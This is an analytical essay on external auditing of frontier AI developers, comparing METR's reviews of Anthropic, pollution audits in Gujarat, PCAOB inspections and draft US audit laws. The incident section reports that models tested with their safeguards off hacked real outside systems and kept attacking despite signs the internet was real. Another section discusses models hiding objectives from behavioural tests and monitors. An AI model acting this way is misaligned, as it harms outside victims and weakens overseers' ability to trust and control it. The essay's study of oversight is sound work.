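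METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) discussed the survey again in May. Anthropic had asked the 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Five initially gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR had written in March that all five had changed their answers, and learned otherwise only when Anthropic told it more about the follow-up.

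The miscount probably made little difference, but the survey had worse problems. The most reassuring answer it offered was a chance of success below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 40% would have chosen it. Anthropic had also followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. An auditor could find the miscount by comparing the report with the survey responses, but would have to consider the questions themselves to see that even a correct count proved little.

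METR concluded that the evidence in this report was inadequate and that, on this evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic. It accepted that the risk was very low because it had seen no sign, in its own tests or in months of public use, that the model could automate research in any important field. A reviewer who had to decide before release would not have had the evidence from public use.

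METR also depended on Anthropic's cooperation. Under a confidentiality agreement, Anthropic could check METR's reviews for sensitive information, and in 2026 it could veto their publication. METR accepted these terms for a pilot but wants to end the veto. It reported that it reworded one minor point in March to protect details of Anthropic's training, and it reported no redactions in May.

Alongside its 2026 reviews of Anthropic, METR began a pilot in February in which it wrote its own assessment instead of reviewing a developer's. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought. According to METR's announcement, reposted as Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could decide which unpublished evidence METR disclosed but had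 no editorial control.

Outside review is not yet routine, even at Anthropic. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi (2026), a trust that helps govern the company could have requested an external review of its August 2026 risk report but had not. Anthropic had its own model, Mythos 5, review the report with access to internal messages, documents and code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A model with that access can search far more records than METR's staff could read, but it is hardly independent of Anthropic.

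### A test environment that was online by mistake

Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests how well it can hack. To measure what the model can do, Anthropic switches off the safeguards that would normally stop it from attacking other computers. Anthropic accepts in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that this is safe only if the test environment is properly contained. The safety of the tests therefore depended on the false claim that the environment had no internet access.

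According to their instructions, the models had no internet access. But some of the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the environments. Three models broke into the real systems of three organisations while trying to complete their exercises. One of them, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that 15 outside computers installed within about an hour. Mythos 5 then used stolen credentials to get into a security company's systems.

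On 21 July OpenAI announced that its models had escaped from a test and reached Hugging Face. That disclosure prompted Anthropic to start searching 141,006 of its own test runs on 23 July, and by 24 July it had identified all three incidents. The two victims it had been able to contact had not noticed the break-ins. Anthropic acknowledged that it could have caught the problem sooner by checking the internet connections before testing or by reading the logs more thoroughly.

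The search also missed an incident, because the AI agents used to find relevant transcripts overlooked another set of runs with internet access. In September Anthropic reported that its staff had come across these transcripts in August while gathering records for METR, and had found a fourth break-in, from January, by an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for Claude to read, and the search found nothing else as serious.

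In January, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outsiders' systems. Nobody at Anthropic knew of the break-in, although the evidence was in the company's transcripts, so Anthropic couldn't have told METR about it when METR reviewed the report on the model in March. METR wrote then that it would have been less confident if the model hadn't been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

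In July Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, because the models had mostly written in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. Its researchers later replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with stronger signs that the internet was real, and the model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards finishing the task, and that the company should not have relied so heavily on what the model wrote. One of Anthropic's new monitors would also have relied on the model's reasoning and treated the targets as simulated, but other monitors would have caught the attack.

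Correct information about internet access would not have prevented every incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test in which Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model still took unauthorised actions.

Barrett and colleagues had foreseen much of this in April. Their list of ways an AI system could cause severe harm without stealth included a safety test in an environment that wrongly had unrestricted internet access, a scenario they rated moderately plausible. They found this hazard by thinking for themselves before relying on the developer's list, as nuclear inspectors do. But only someone with access to a developer's records could have discovered that it had already happened. Anthropic has since agreed to let METR investigate all four incidents, with wide access to transcripts and to employees,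 who may share confidential information.

### Can tests of behaviour establish that a model is safe?

Suppose an auditor could confirm that every test result in a safety case was genuine. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that this still wouldn't be enough for the most serious claims. Their argument has four premises:

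- Laws and official guidance increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, will not escape human control and lacks catastrophic abilities.
- Developers respond mainly with tests of the model's behaviour.
- A model that conceals an objective during testing can produce the same results as a model that has no such objective.
- Telling the two apart requires evidence from inside the model, which outside evaluators usually lack the access to collect.

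They conclude that assurance on these points is "fragile", meaning that the evidence doesn't support the claim even if the claim is true. They accept that tests work well for narrower claims, such as the claim that a model has a given ability.

The premise about the law is the weakest. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 laws and guidelines in their paper against the official texts. A developer can assess and reduce risks under the EU's AI Act, or publish its assessments under California's SB 53, without proving that its model has no hidden objectives.

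The premise about developers' evidence fits DeepMind's safety case, which relied almost entirely on tests. It fits Anthropic's reports less well, because they also drew on studies of the model's internal workings and on monitoring of real use.

The results would be identical for a model that always recognises a test and always behaves well in it. Tests still provide some information about a less consistent model, such as the one in the earlier example that recognised half its tests, although a single pass is less informative. Researchers can also go beyond standard tests. Anthropic learned a lot about Mythos 5 by changing the evidence it saw and observing its behaviour, while analysis of the model's internals gave only weak evidence that its statements didn't match its internal state.

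Methods for detecting deception from a model's internal activity are improving. Seth and Sankarapu cite research on linear probes, simple detectors trained on that activity, which caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But the researchers had access that outside evaluators normally lack, and a probe may respond to something that merely accompanies deception. Seth and Sankarapu would therefore also disable parts of the model to see whether its behaviour changes, and compare the model before and after safety training. They want to start with voluntary trials, with the results published even when an outside evaluator fails to reproduce the developer's findings.

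A regulator needs to know that the risk from a model is acceptable, and may not need to settle whether the model has hidden objectives. A developer can reduce the risk by limiting what the model can reach, monitoring it and being ready to shut it down. Seth and Sankarapu reply that this argument works only while the restrictions hold. The incidents at Anthropic support them, since everyone was relying on a restriction that didn't exist. But safety cases that depend on restrictions are easier to audit, because an auditor can check whether a machine is connected to the internet far more easily than whether a model has a hidden objective.

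### Which records could an auditor sample?

Barrett and colleagues want developers to give reviewers run logs, transcripts, system settings, and examples of failures and near misses. With the training records that METR asked about, an auditor would have five main kinds of record to sample.

| Record | What to check | Fault it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation logs | Model version, number of attempts, marking | A false score, or failed attempts that the developer left out |
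| Transcripts | Instructions, and whether the model cheated or recognised the test | Poor testing, or bad behaviour missing from the summary |
| Training records | What the training rewarded and penalised | A false assurance that the model has not learned to hide its reasoning |
| Deployment settings | Version on sale, tools, permissions, network access, monitoring | A safety case that describes a different system |
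| Incident records | Complaints, near misses and the response to them | A known failure that the safety case omits |

Developers have already reported errors and gaps that such checks could find. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected its published account of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which had described a change in marking that it had not yet made when it ran the test. Anthropic also told METR that its scan of Opus 4.6's training tasks, meant to find any that might reward seeking power, had failed to run on 4% of them. Staff then did a basic check of those tasks by hand. METR also recommended extending monitoring of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, from 10% of use to nearly all of it. With 10% monitored, an auditor who read only the monitor's alerts would learn nothing about the rest.

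Which records an auditor checks can matter more than how many. The first three break-ins took place in six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic searched. An auditor who read 299 of those runs at random would have had about a 1% chance of seeing any of the six, and would have had to read about 55,000 for a 95% chance. But a simple connection test in the right environment could have shown that it had internet access, even if no model had yet used that access.

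Auditors also need to know which records exist. Anthropic's first search missed the January break-in because the relevant transcripts weren't in the set it searched, so even a perfect reading of all 141,006 runs would not have found it. An auditor should check the developer's list of runs against records of computer use and take part of the sample from runs the developer considers irrelevant. At Heron's developer, those might well include the records of the volunteer trial.

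## Who should choose, pay and check the auditor?

An auditor who wants a company to rehire them has a reason to go easy on it. In an experiment in India, false reports that factories met pollution limits fell by 80% after the factories stopped choosing and paying their own auditors and engineers began repeating some of the auditors' work. The AI audit rules that American lawmakers wrote in 2026 ban the most obvious conflicts of interest, but developers would still hire their own auditors.

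Suppose an audit firm earns $2 million a year from Heron's developer and hopes to keep the work for five more years. That $10 million depends on the developer's goodwill. A law against paying extra for a clean report hardly changes this, because the reward for leniency is next year's contract. Nor does the developer need to ask for anything improper. If one firm insists on the original test logs and another accepts a summary, the developer can hire the second, and other firms will notice.

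### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required many of its most polluting factories to hire private auditors since 1996. The auditor visits in three different seasons, measures the plant's air and water pollution, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. Under the rules, auditors needed technical qualifications and fresh certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years running, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant, would have cost around 40,000 rupees, so some auditors had probably not taken all the readings.

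Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report a two-year experiment in which they and the regulator tried something else. Of 473 plants in two regions, they put 233, chosen at random, under a new system. It differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
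- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

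Towards the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at some of the plants under the old system. The auditors of these plants didn't know this might happen, and 29% of their readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they looked plausible and attracted little attention. The new system cut false passes by 23 percentage points, or 80%.

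Under the old system, auditors' readings were on average 0.30 standard deviations lower than the engineers'. The new system raised reported pollution by 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations, closing at least half of that gap. Some of the gap may have reflected a real difference in pollution, since plants knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters harder that day. But plants had this warning under both systems, so it doesn't explain why the new one produced more accurate reports.

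Some audit firms (15 of the 34 in the second year) worked under both systems at once. They reported more truthfully at the plants assigned to them than at those that had hired them. The improvement therefore doesn't seem to have come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

About six months after the last audits, an independent survey also found that pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk of penalties. Gujarat's regulator often punished violations, and for serious ones it could have a plant's electricity cut off. If the regulator had ignored the reports, accurate auditing would have given the plants little reason to change.

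Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed, although other evidence suggests that paying for accuracy helped. They argue that the changes depend on each other. Higher pay alone would not stop a plant from bribing its auditor. Repeat readings would be less effective if plants still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would bring in work. An auditor whom the plant can't dismiss will still skip the measurements if the fee doesn't cover them.

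The experiment covered small and medium-sized plants in one industry in one Indian state. AI developers are much richer, and a safety case is harder to check than the smoke from a boiler. I still give the experiment a lot of weight because it measured what auditors reported, what was true, and what the audited companies did next. Few studies of auditing measure all three.

### How inspectors check financial auditors

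American listed companies also hire and pay their own auditors. In 2002 Congress left that arrangement in place but created the PCAOB to set auditing standards and inspect the auditors' work. Its inspectors visit the largest audit firms every year and the others at least once every three years. They pick some of each firm's audits, examine part of each one, and publish a report.

The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Ernst & Young LLP* (2026) shows how the board selects audits to inspect. Of the 64 audits it examined, it picked 48 for risk and 12 at random, and a team that studies emerging topics picked the other four. The board's most serious category of deficiency is for audits in which the firm gave its opinion without enough evidence to support it.

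| Inspection year | Deficient among audits picked for risk | Deficient among the other audits |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 19 of 43 (44%) | 3 of 16 (19%) |
| 2024 | 17 of 48 (35%) | 1 of 16 (6%) |
| 2025 | 3 of 48 (6%) | 0 of 16 |

Inspectors found problems much more often where they expected them, so their judgement of risk seems good. The random picks mainly stop the firm from predicting which audits will be inspected. There are too few to measure the firm's overall quality, since finding no problems in a random sample of 12 is compatible with a true problem rate of up to about 22%. The PCAOB warns that its selection as a whole is not representative. The Center for Audit Quality, which speaks for the profession, similarly cautions in its guide *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) against treating the findings as a comprehensive assessment of a firm.

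A company's accounts can be right even if the audit was deficient. Of Ernst & Young's 18 deficient audits in 2024, one led the client to restate its accounts. But the inspectors often can't tell whether accounts are wrong, because they have no direct access to the company's books or managers and see only the auditor's papers and what the company has published. The engineers in Gujarat, by contrast, could go back to the plant and measure again.

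Across the 143 firms inspected in 2025, 23% of the 780 audits were deficient, according to Jha (2026), in *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*. The PCAOB's earlier *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) put the rate at 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. At the four largest firms, the rate fell from 20% to 8% in one year. Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, gives rates of 5% for Deloitte and Ernst & Young, 9% for PwC and 13% for KPMG, but 33% for Grant Thornton and 34% for BDO. Inspectors faulted 66% of the brokerage firm audits they examined in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

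### Better auditors or gentler inspectors?

The House of Representatives voted in 2025 for a bill that would have abolished the board, but the Senate removed that provision, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises the board, then replaced all but one of the board's members, cut its budget and made it reduce its staff.

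The CLS Blue Sky Blog post questions whether the big firms improved as much as the 2025 figures suggest. It calculates that a fall this large would happen by chance about once in 14,000 times, and that the earlier trend pointed to a rate of 14% to 17% instead of 8%. The writer suspects that the board or the SEC removed findings the inspectors had proposed, but admits that this is speculation.

The calculation rules out luck only if the inspectors examined similar audits in both years, and the PCAOB cautions that the mix of audits changes. The rate also fell from 53% to 32% at small American firms outside the big networks, and these small firms have much less political influence. That fits a general change in the audits or the inspections better than it fits a favour to the largest firms. In October the PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, said the board was still working out what had produced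 the results.

Outsiders can't settle the question, because the law keeps the draft reports confidential. A deficiency rate depends on both how strict the inspectors are and how good the auditors are, so anyone who set up a similar body for AI would have the same trouble interpreting its results. It would help to recheck a random group of audits every year by a fixed method, separately from the risky ones, and to publish that group's deficiency rate separately.

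Logothetis wants inspectors to make more use of the audit firms' own assessments of which clients are risky, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). The firms know their clients well, and he thinks the change could allow more inspections. But it would give the firms some influence over which of their audits the inspectors read, so the audits picked at random would matter more. In June the board proposed dropping a rule requiring the largest firms to hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls (Corso, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*, 2026).

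Even after the cuts, the PCAOB's 2027 budget is $350 million (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). That is 35 times the annual budget of CAISSI, the US government's AI testing centre.

### Illinois requires an annual audit

On 6 July 2026, Illinois's governor signed Senate Bill 315, which requires annual audits from 2028. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which rewrote the whole bill in May, requires every frontier-model developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an outside auditor. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result. The auditor must have, or hire, people with expertise in the safety of frontier models.

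These rules would stop a developer from hiring a firm it partly owns or paying a bonus for a clean report, but the developer could still replace a strict auditor with a lenient one the following year. Gujarat's old system at least made plants change auditors after three years, and it still produced false readings.

The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published. To protect trade secrets and security, the developer may require the auditor to read the material on its premises, and may limit what the auditor can note down, copy or keep. Some of this caution is sensible, because a stolen file on Heron's safeguards could help someone get round them. But PCAOB inspectors depend on the papers an auditor keeps. If an AI auditor leaves with no notes, a second auditor checking the work may have to start again.

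The auditor's report states whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material departures, and assesses the developer's internal controls. It also has to explain the auditor's methods and any conflicts of interest among the staff. Within 30 days, the developer publishes a redacted copy and sends the same version to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the May text still lets the developer redact it, so they might not see the passages that worried the auditor most.

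This is a compliance audit, so an auditor with the test log could catch Heron's false score but would have little reason to question the bad inference.

### California's registry and the White House accord

California's governor signed two laws on 9 September 2026 that deal with the supply of auditors. SB 813 provides for voluntary verification of AI systems by independent organisations, and AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors. A registry could help a regulator see who the auditors are and whether the same few firms carry out most audits. But it doesn't determine who audits whom, and the developers with the most to hide are the least likely to volunteer for verification.

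The White House's AI accord of 29 September has the shortest timetable. Its signatories agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, at least a year before the Illinois audits start. Hiring an auditor takes much less time than auditing a frontier developer, so meeting the deadline will reveal little about how thorough the audits are. The contract terms matter more, especially whether the auditor can demand records and whether the developer can end the contract after a bad report.

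### The FRONTIER Act

Republican congressman Jay Obernolte proposes two kinds of audit in the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a July bill that is not yet law. The first is an annual compliance audit much like the one in Illinois, with the same bans on financial interests and result-based fees. It would apply to developers that had earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. The auditor would have access to the developer's staff and systems.

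The second kind would apply only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. Each would have to hire a federally licensed independent verification organisation. The verifier would judge whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards were adequate, a separate question from whether the developer had followed its own rules. A verifier that knew about laboratory work could object that Heron's framework tested the wrong thing.

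The bill's standard of adequacy is hard to apply. Under the bill, safeguards are good enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Nobody can measure either one well, and a very useful model could pass with a larger risk than a less useful one. Without detailed guidance, two verifiers could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the verifiers. Applicants would have to describe their tests and methods and show that they were independent of the AI industry. A verifier would lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the verifier had pointed out the problem and the developer had failed to act on its advice. This rule comes closest to Gujarat's payments for accuracy. But Gujarat's engineers could discover a false reading within weeks, whereas a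 verifier might approve inadequate safeguards for years before anything went wrong. The bill would also protect verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, unless their wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury.

The verifier would have better access than the auditor in Illinois. It could see unredacted records, and the developer could impose security rules only if they were narrowly tailored. The verifier would have to describe any limits on its access, so readers would at least know what it had not seen. It would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The verifier and the developer would both keep the supporting material for five years, and officials could read all of it.

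A developer that refused access, or misled the government in its response to the verifier's report, could face a fine of up to $1 million for each day the violation continued. Over three months the fine could reach about $90 million. In the earlier example, Heron's developer stood to gain $500 million by selling three months early, so the fine alone would not deter it. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A verifier who found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it.

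The developer would still choose its verifier. The bill bars compliance auditors from taking fees that depend on the audit's result. It has no such ban for verifiers and leaves their conflicts of interest to later regulations, where officials could add one.

The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate assessment findings". This is the closest equivalent to Gujarat's repeat readings in either the Illinois text or the federal bill. But officials would not have to use the power, would not choose cases at random, and could ask the same verifier to repeat its own work.

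| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor? | What does the auditor judge? | Who checks the auditor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat experiment | Researchers, at random | Pollution levels | Engineers repeat a random 20% of readings |
| US financial audit | The company | Accounts and financial controls | PCAOB inspectors, who mostly pick risky audits |
| Illinois SB 315 (May text) | The developer | Compliance with the Act's rules and the developer's framework | Nobody, under the audit rules |
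| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | The developer | Compliance with its own framework | Nobody, under the audit rules |
| FRONTIER Act, verification | The developer, among licensed verifiers | Whether the safeguards are adequate | Officials, who license verifiers and can order a repeat |

### Four levels of assurance

"Audited" can mean that someone read a company's summary or that someone spent months in its records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels so that readers know how much they can conclude from an audit. The scale measures how much the auditor has to rely on the company's own statements.

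At level 1, which matches the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and mainly draws conclusions about a particular system. At level 2, the auditor sees more unpublished information, depends less on the company's statements, and looks at the company as a whole. For Heron, a level 1 auditor might examine the test report and some transcripts. A level 2 auditor might also interview the testers and compare the list of tests with records of computer use, which would give it a much better chance of finding the volunteer trial.

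Levels 3 and 4 would require auditors to take even less on trust. At level 4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues accept that neither level is technically or organisationally possible yet, and want research and trials to make them possible. They recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general, and level 2 soon for the leading developers.

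An auditor needs deeper access at each higher level. Depending on the level and the audit's scope, this could include the model's internal workings, training processes, records of how the company used its computing power, minutes of decisions, and interviews with staff. To protect secrets, a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on site, or an AI system could analyse it and pass on only the results. The AI system would then need checking too, since the company might control it or choose what it reads.

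Under the proposal, auditors would verify a company's claims and also judge its practices against its own policies, the law and the industry's best practice. They would choose their own measures and need not accept the company's. Each finding would state the conditions under which it held and would lapse when those conditions changed. For instance, if Heron's developer replaced the model's safeguards, the audit's findings about the old safeguards would not apply to the new ones.

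To keep auditors independent, Brundage and colleagues want them to disclose their financial ties, wait before moving between audit firms and developers, and work under standard terms that make it harder for developers to shop for a lenient auditor. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, and for a body like the PCAOB that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Several of the contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and could gain work from compulsory audits, though they are also among the few people who have tried this kind of review.

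### Is it too early to require audits?

Industry critics object that nobody has settled the standards for auditing a frontier developer and that too few people are qualified to do it. If audits are required too soon, firms that don't understand the models could issue confident reports, which the public might trust more than it should. Auditors could also fall back on checking paperwork, which they already know how to do.

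There is a shortage of auditors. Brundage and colleagues describe the standards as nascent, and list quality control and the growth of the profession among the most urgent problems. But a legal duty with a start date gives people a reason to train and to write standards. Without one, developers can keep postponing audits until the profession is ready, while nobody pays for it to develop. Illinois allows about a year and a half before the duty begins. Under the FRONTIER Act, the duty to hire a verifier would begin no sooner than a year after officials had licensed one that could take on a client, and Congress's audit office would report every year on whether there were enough verifiers.

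Some checks, such as comparing a reported score with a log, don't need a mature profession. Judging whether a model is safe enough to release is much harder, and the critics have a stronger case there. Lawmakers could therefore require factual checks first and add judgements of adequacy later. The risk is that they never take the second step, and that readers meanwhile mistake a compliance report for a finding of safety.

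More auditors and clearer standards would not remove the conflict of interest. In the first year of the experiment, Gujarat had 42 certified audit firms working and standard methods for measuring each pollutant, but firms auditing under the old system still passed plants that were over the limit.

### Using Gujarat's safeguards with fewer auditors

Assignment works mainly because the audited company no longer chooses its auditor, so it could still work for frontier AI developers, even though far fewer than 42 firms could audit one. If a regulator picked among three qualified firms and excluded any with a conflict of interest, a reputation for leniency would no longer bring in work. The regulator could appoint each firm for a few years, giving it time to learn how the developer worked, and bar the developer from dismissing it. Picking at random when more than one firm was suitable would also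 make it harder for anyone to influence the official responsible for the choice.

A regulator could collect a levy from developers and pay the auditors itself, much as Obernolte's bill would charge large developers a fee to cover the cost of a federal register. The levy would have to be high enough to cover the work, or auditors would cut corners as they did in Gujarat, whoever paid them.

Repeat checks would need a different design from Gujarat's because each AI auditor would do few audits. If each reading in Gujarat had an independent 20% chance of selection, the engineers had about an 89% chance of repeating at least one of ten falsified readings. If a regulator repeated one AI audit in five, it would have only a 36% chance of repeating at least one of the two audits that an auditor with two clients did in a year. A regulator should therefore recheck part of every audit. A second team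 could re-mark Heron's 50 answers or rerun the laboratory problems on a stored copy of the model, and the first auditor would not know in advance which parts the team would choose.

This works for facts that two competent people should agree on. Whether Heron's low score means a novice would also fail is a judgement, and a second auditor might disagree without showing which of them was wrong. Paying auditors to agree on such questions could teach them to give the expected answer. A regulator could pay for accuracy on the facts and publish the reasons for any disagreement about the judgements.

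The second team should also search the developer's records for omissions such as the volunteer trial, which it would not find by retracing the first auditor's steps.

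## What do opponents, duties of candour and publication add?

US patent examiners spend roughly 20 hours on each application and normally hear only from the applicant. If the patent later proves valuable, a rival can pay to challenge it. AI developers' safety evidence also gets a one-sided review, if it gets one at all, but hardly anyone has a formal right to contest it afterwards. An opponent could be especially useful for finding omissions, such as Heron's volunteer trial, because an auditor who starts from the safety case has no mention of them to trace.

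### Rivals who challenge patents

A patent examiner looks for earlier patents and publications that describe the same invention or make it obvious. In 2001 the law professor Mark Lemley argued that the US Patent Office was right to do this quickly, and called its approach "rational ignorance". Most patents are worth little, and their owners never enforce them. He and the economist Carl Shapiro later estimated that about 1.5% of patents are litigated and about 0.1% reach trial. On this view, it is cheaper for courts to examine the few important patents thoroughly than for the office to examine every application that way.

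Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman redid Lemley's calculation in 2019 with better data and reached the opposite conclusion. They estimated that giving examiners more time would save more in later disputes than it cost. Even if Lemley was right about patents, his argument doesn't apply to frontier AI, because nearly every major model matters and a court can't undo a harmful release the way it can cancel a bad patent.

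Since 2012 challengers have had a cheaper route than the courts. In an inter partes review, anyone except the owner can ask administrative judges at the Patent Office to cancel a patent on the basis of earlier patents and publications. The office received about 1,300 petitions for these and similar trials in the year to September 2024, when it granted more than 300,000 patents. It agreed to hear about two-thirds of the petitions it decided on. In about 70% of final decisions, the judges rejected every patent claim they considered. That rate can't be applied to patents in general, because challengers pick valuable patents that look weak, in effect taking a risk-based sample at their own expense.

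The office has since made challenges harder. In 2025 it began refusing petitions for reasons unrelated to the quality of the patent, for example because the patent was more than six years old and its owner had come to rely on it. That October the office's director took over deciding which petitions to hear. He also proposed rules that would make challengers give up some of their arguments in court. The share of petitions that led to a trial fell sharply in 2025. Supporters of the changes say that owners need certainty and that large companies have attacked the same patents repeatedly. The case for a light early review assumes that someone can challenge the result later, so it weakens as challenges become harder.

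A rival AI lab would have the money and skill to test Heron once it was on sale. Anthropic and OpenAI did similar work in 2025, when they tested some of each other's models and published the results. But a lab that persuaded a regulator to demand human trials of Heron would probably have to run them on its own next model too. Rivals would be keener to report a fault that only Heron had.

### The surveillance court's outside advisers

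Since 2015 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has had a list of outside lawyers and technical experts who can qualify for access to secret material. A judge must appoint one as an adviser when an application raises a new or significant question of law, unless she decides that the appointment is inappropriate. She may appoint one in any other case. The adviser can see the application and other material that the judge considers relevant. In 2024 Congress also required judges to appoint an adviser, with a similar exception, when the court conducts its periodic review of Section 702 surveillance.

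The court usually appoints advisers only a few times a year, mostly for difficult legal questions. None took part in the four Carter Page applications. An ordinary application seldom raises new law, so the rule is unlikely to bring in an opponent when an application leaves out a fact.

In the Reiss Center on Law and Security's *Top Experts Analyze Inspector General’s Report Finding Problems in FBI Surveillance Process* (2020), Liza Goitein of the Brennan Center, a legal institute, suggested that the advisers could instead check the FBI's supporting files, or even its whole case files, before the court approved surveillance of a US person. She accepted that this would slow the court considerably. The Senate voted 77 to 19 that May to give advisers a larger role, but the bill never became law.

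A regulator could appoint someone to argue against Heron's release in the same way. Her motive would come from the job, and the regulator would pay her and arrange access. But if she could see only what the regulator already had, she would learn nothing about the volunteer trial. She would need the right to request records from the developer, as an auditor can.

### Hearings on nuclear licences

Anyone with interests that a US nuclear licence might affect can ask for a hearing, and people who live near the plant usually qualify. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules, an objector normally has 60 days to file after public notice of the application. They must raise at least one specific issue that matters to the licensing decision, support it with facts or expert opinion, and show a genuine dispute with the applicant. A panel of judges holds a hearing if it accepts the issue.

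State governments, environmental organisations and local groups raise most of the objections. Congress doesn't let the commission pay objectors' costs, so a local group may have to find its own engineers to argue with those of a large utility.

There is little systematic evidence on whether these hearings make reactors safer. In 1974 an appeal board of the commission's predecessor wrote that public participation had often demonstrably helped, but the board was describing its own proceedings. The delays are easier to see. The owner of Indian Point, near New York City, applied to renew its licences in 2007, and the dispute lasted until a settlement in 2017. The plant kept running in the meantime, but a new reactor would have had to wait.

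At the San Onofre nuclear plant in California, a right to a hearing seems to have mattered before any hearing took place. In January 2012 a tube leaked in a nearly new steam generator, and inspectors found unexpected wear in many other tubes. The operator wanted to restart one of the two reactors at reduced power. Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, argued that the plan amounted to a licence change, which would carry a right to a hearing. A panel agreed in May 2013. Less than a month later, before any hearing on whether the restart would be safe, the operator closed the plant for good, citing uncertainty about when it could restart.

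AI also has strongly motivated opponents. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) describes a coalition of online safety and consumer groups that sued five leading AI companies in November to halt further development. Under rules like the nuclear ones, the groups would have to identify a specific fault in one model's safety case. A virologist could do that for Heron by reading a published summary and objecting to the bad inference from the model's score.

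| Opponent | Motive | Who pays | Access | Closest AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patent challenger | Wants to sell a product or avoid damages | The challenger | Public patents and publications | A rival lab |
| Surveillance court adviser | Appointed to assist the court | The court | Secret material the judge considers relevant | An expert whom the regulator appoints |
| Nuclear objector | Lives nearby, or opposes the plant | The objector | Public application; some sensitive papers on request | An advocacy group or independent scientist |

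### What a duty of candour did to patent applications

The law can require applicants to disclose unfavourable information rather than rely on an opponent to find it. Everyone substantially involved in a US patent application, including the inventor and the lawyer, must tell the patent office whatever they know that is material to whether the invention deserves a patent, though they don't have to search for such information. If a court later finds that they deceived the office, it can hold the whole patent unenforceable, including parts unrelated to the deception.

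Applicants responded by disclosing far more than examiners could use. They couldn't be sure what a judge would consider material years later, so many submitted long lists of documents without explaining why any of them mattered. An examiner with 20 hours could easily miss a damaging document among hundreds. Companies accused of infringing patents also began alleging deceit almost routinely. One study estimated that such allegations appeared in 80% of infringement cases.

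In *Therasense v. Becton Dickinson* (2011), the main US appeals court for patents cited that study when it tightened the rules for challengers. A challenger must now usually show that the patent office would have refused the patent if it had known the hidden fact. Intent to deceive must also be the single most reasonable explanation of the evidence. The first requirement does not apply to flagrant misconduct, such as filing a false affidavit.

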